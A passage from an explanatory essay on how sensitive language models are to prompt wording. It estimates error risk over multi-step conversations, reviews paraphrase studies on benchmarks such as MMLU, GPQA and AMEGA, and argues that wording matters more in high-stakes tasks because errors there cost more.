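The chance of at least one error depends heavily on why errors occur and whether they are corrected. If 2% of users write in a style that confuses the model at every step, and nobody else has any trouble, the chance for a randomly chosen user is 2%, however many steps there are. If long conversations make the model less reliable, so that the risk rises evenly from 2% at the first step to 5% at the tenth, the chance over all ten steps is about 30%. If the risk stays at 2% per step and a person or program corrects half the errors as they occur, the chance of at least one uncorrected error in ten steps is about 10%.

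The calculation also leaves out errors that the wording prevents. In the French study, the heavier edits turned 3.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers from right to wrong and 1.6% from wrong to right, for a net loss of 1.8 points. If the edits only added noise, the two figures would be equal and the average step would be no less accurate. A full estimate of the risk over ten steps needs the total error rate under each style, because an error unrelated to wording can ruin the task just as easily.

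### More variation or costlier errors

"Wording matters most in high-stakes tasks" could mean that answers vary more with wording in those tasks, or that the same variation does more harm. The evidence for greater variation is mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for a smaller share of the variance on TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out false answers, than on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that models have reached similar levels of knowledge on MMLU and GPQA, so the main remaining difference between models is their sensitivity to wording. Frequent guessing could also explain the larger share on GPQA, since a guess between several unlikely options is easy to change. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less variation, because the total variance also differs between tests.

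Harder questions are not always more sensitive to paraphrasing. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two models with 7 billion parameters on an easy and a difficult set of school science questions. Mistral-7B had the largest drop, losing 10 points from a starting score of 84% on the easy set, or about 12% of its score. On the difficult set, it lost 6 or 7 points from 75%, or 8 to 9% of its score. These net losses don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

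Models aren't necessarily uncertain about high-stakes questions. Scores on AMEGA's clinical cases fell only slightly after rewording, although an average over more than a thousand grading criteria can hide changes that matter to a patient. The evidence about small probability gaps suggests that rewording is more likely to change the answer to a quiz question about an obscure footballer than the answer to a doctor's question that every model can answer.

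The argument that errors do more harm is much stronger, because it doesn't require answers to vary more. Suppose rewording introduces an error into 10% of quiz answers and 1% of answers about drug doses, and that a wrong quiz answer does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose does 1,000. The expected harm from rewording is then 0.1 units per quiz question and 10 units per dose question. Wording matters 100 times as much for the doses, even though it introduces errors one-tenth as often.

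To find out whether high-stakes tasks also produce more variation, researchers would need to compare medical or legal questions with everyday ones that a model answers with similar confidence. They would reword both sets in the same ways and repeat each prompt. If the answers changed equally often in both sets, uncertainty would explain the variation, and the medical or legal subject would only make errors more harmful.
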